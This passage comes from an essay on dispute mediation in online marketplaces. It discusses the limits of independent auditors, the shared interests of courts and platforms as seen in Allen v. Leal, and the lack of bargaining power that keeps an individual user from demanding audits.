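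Separating the roles does little to counter interests that the enforcers share. Courts want fewer trials, marketplaces want fewer open cases, and even an honest auditor may come to see a high settlement rate as a sign that mediation is working well. In *Allen v. Leal*, the federal judge was gravely concerned about the parents' "frontal attack on the mediation process itself", and suggested that trying to upset the settlement was an abuse. A court that sends people to mediation has an interest in defending its own programme, so it isn't entirely impartial when it judges complaints about that programme.

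An auditor also can't fix a bad rule. If the rules allow a single 24-hour window to answer an offer, the auditor will report that the mediator applied that window faithfully to everyone. It can publish statistics showing that people who can't afford an arbitrator settle for less, but someone else has to make the marketplace act on them.

An independent auditor also cannot force a reluctant marketplace to hire it. A court or public agency that commissions a mediator can insist on logs and audits before it signs the contract, and a large trade association can require them before it recommends a marketplace to its members. Ana has no such bargaining power. Unless a legislature requires independent audits, she will have one only if the marketplace agreed to it before her dispute began.
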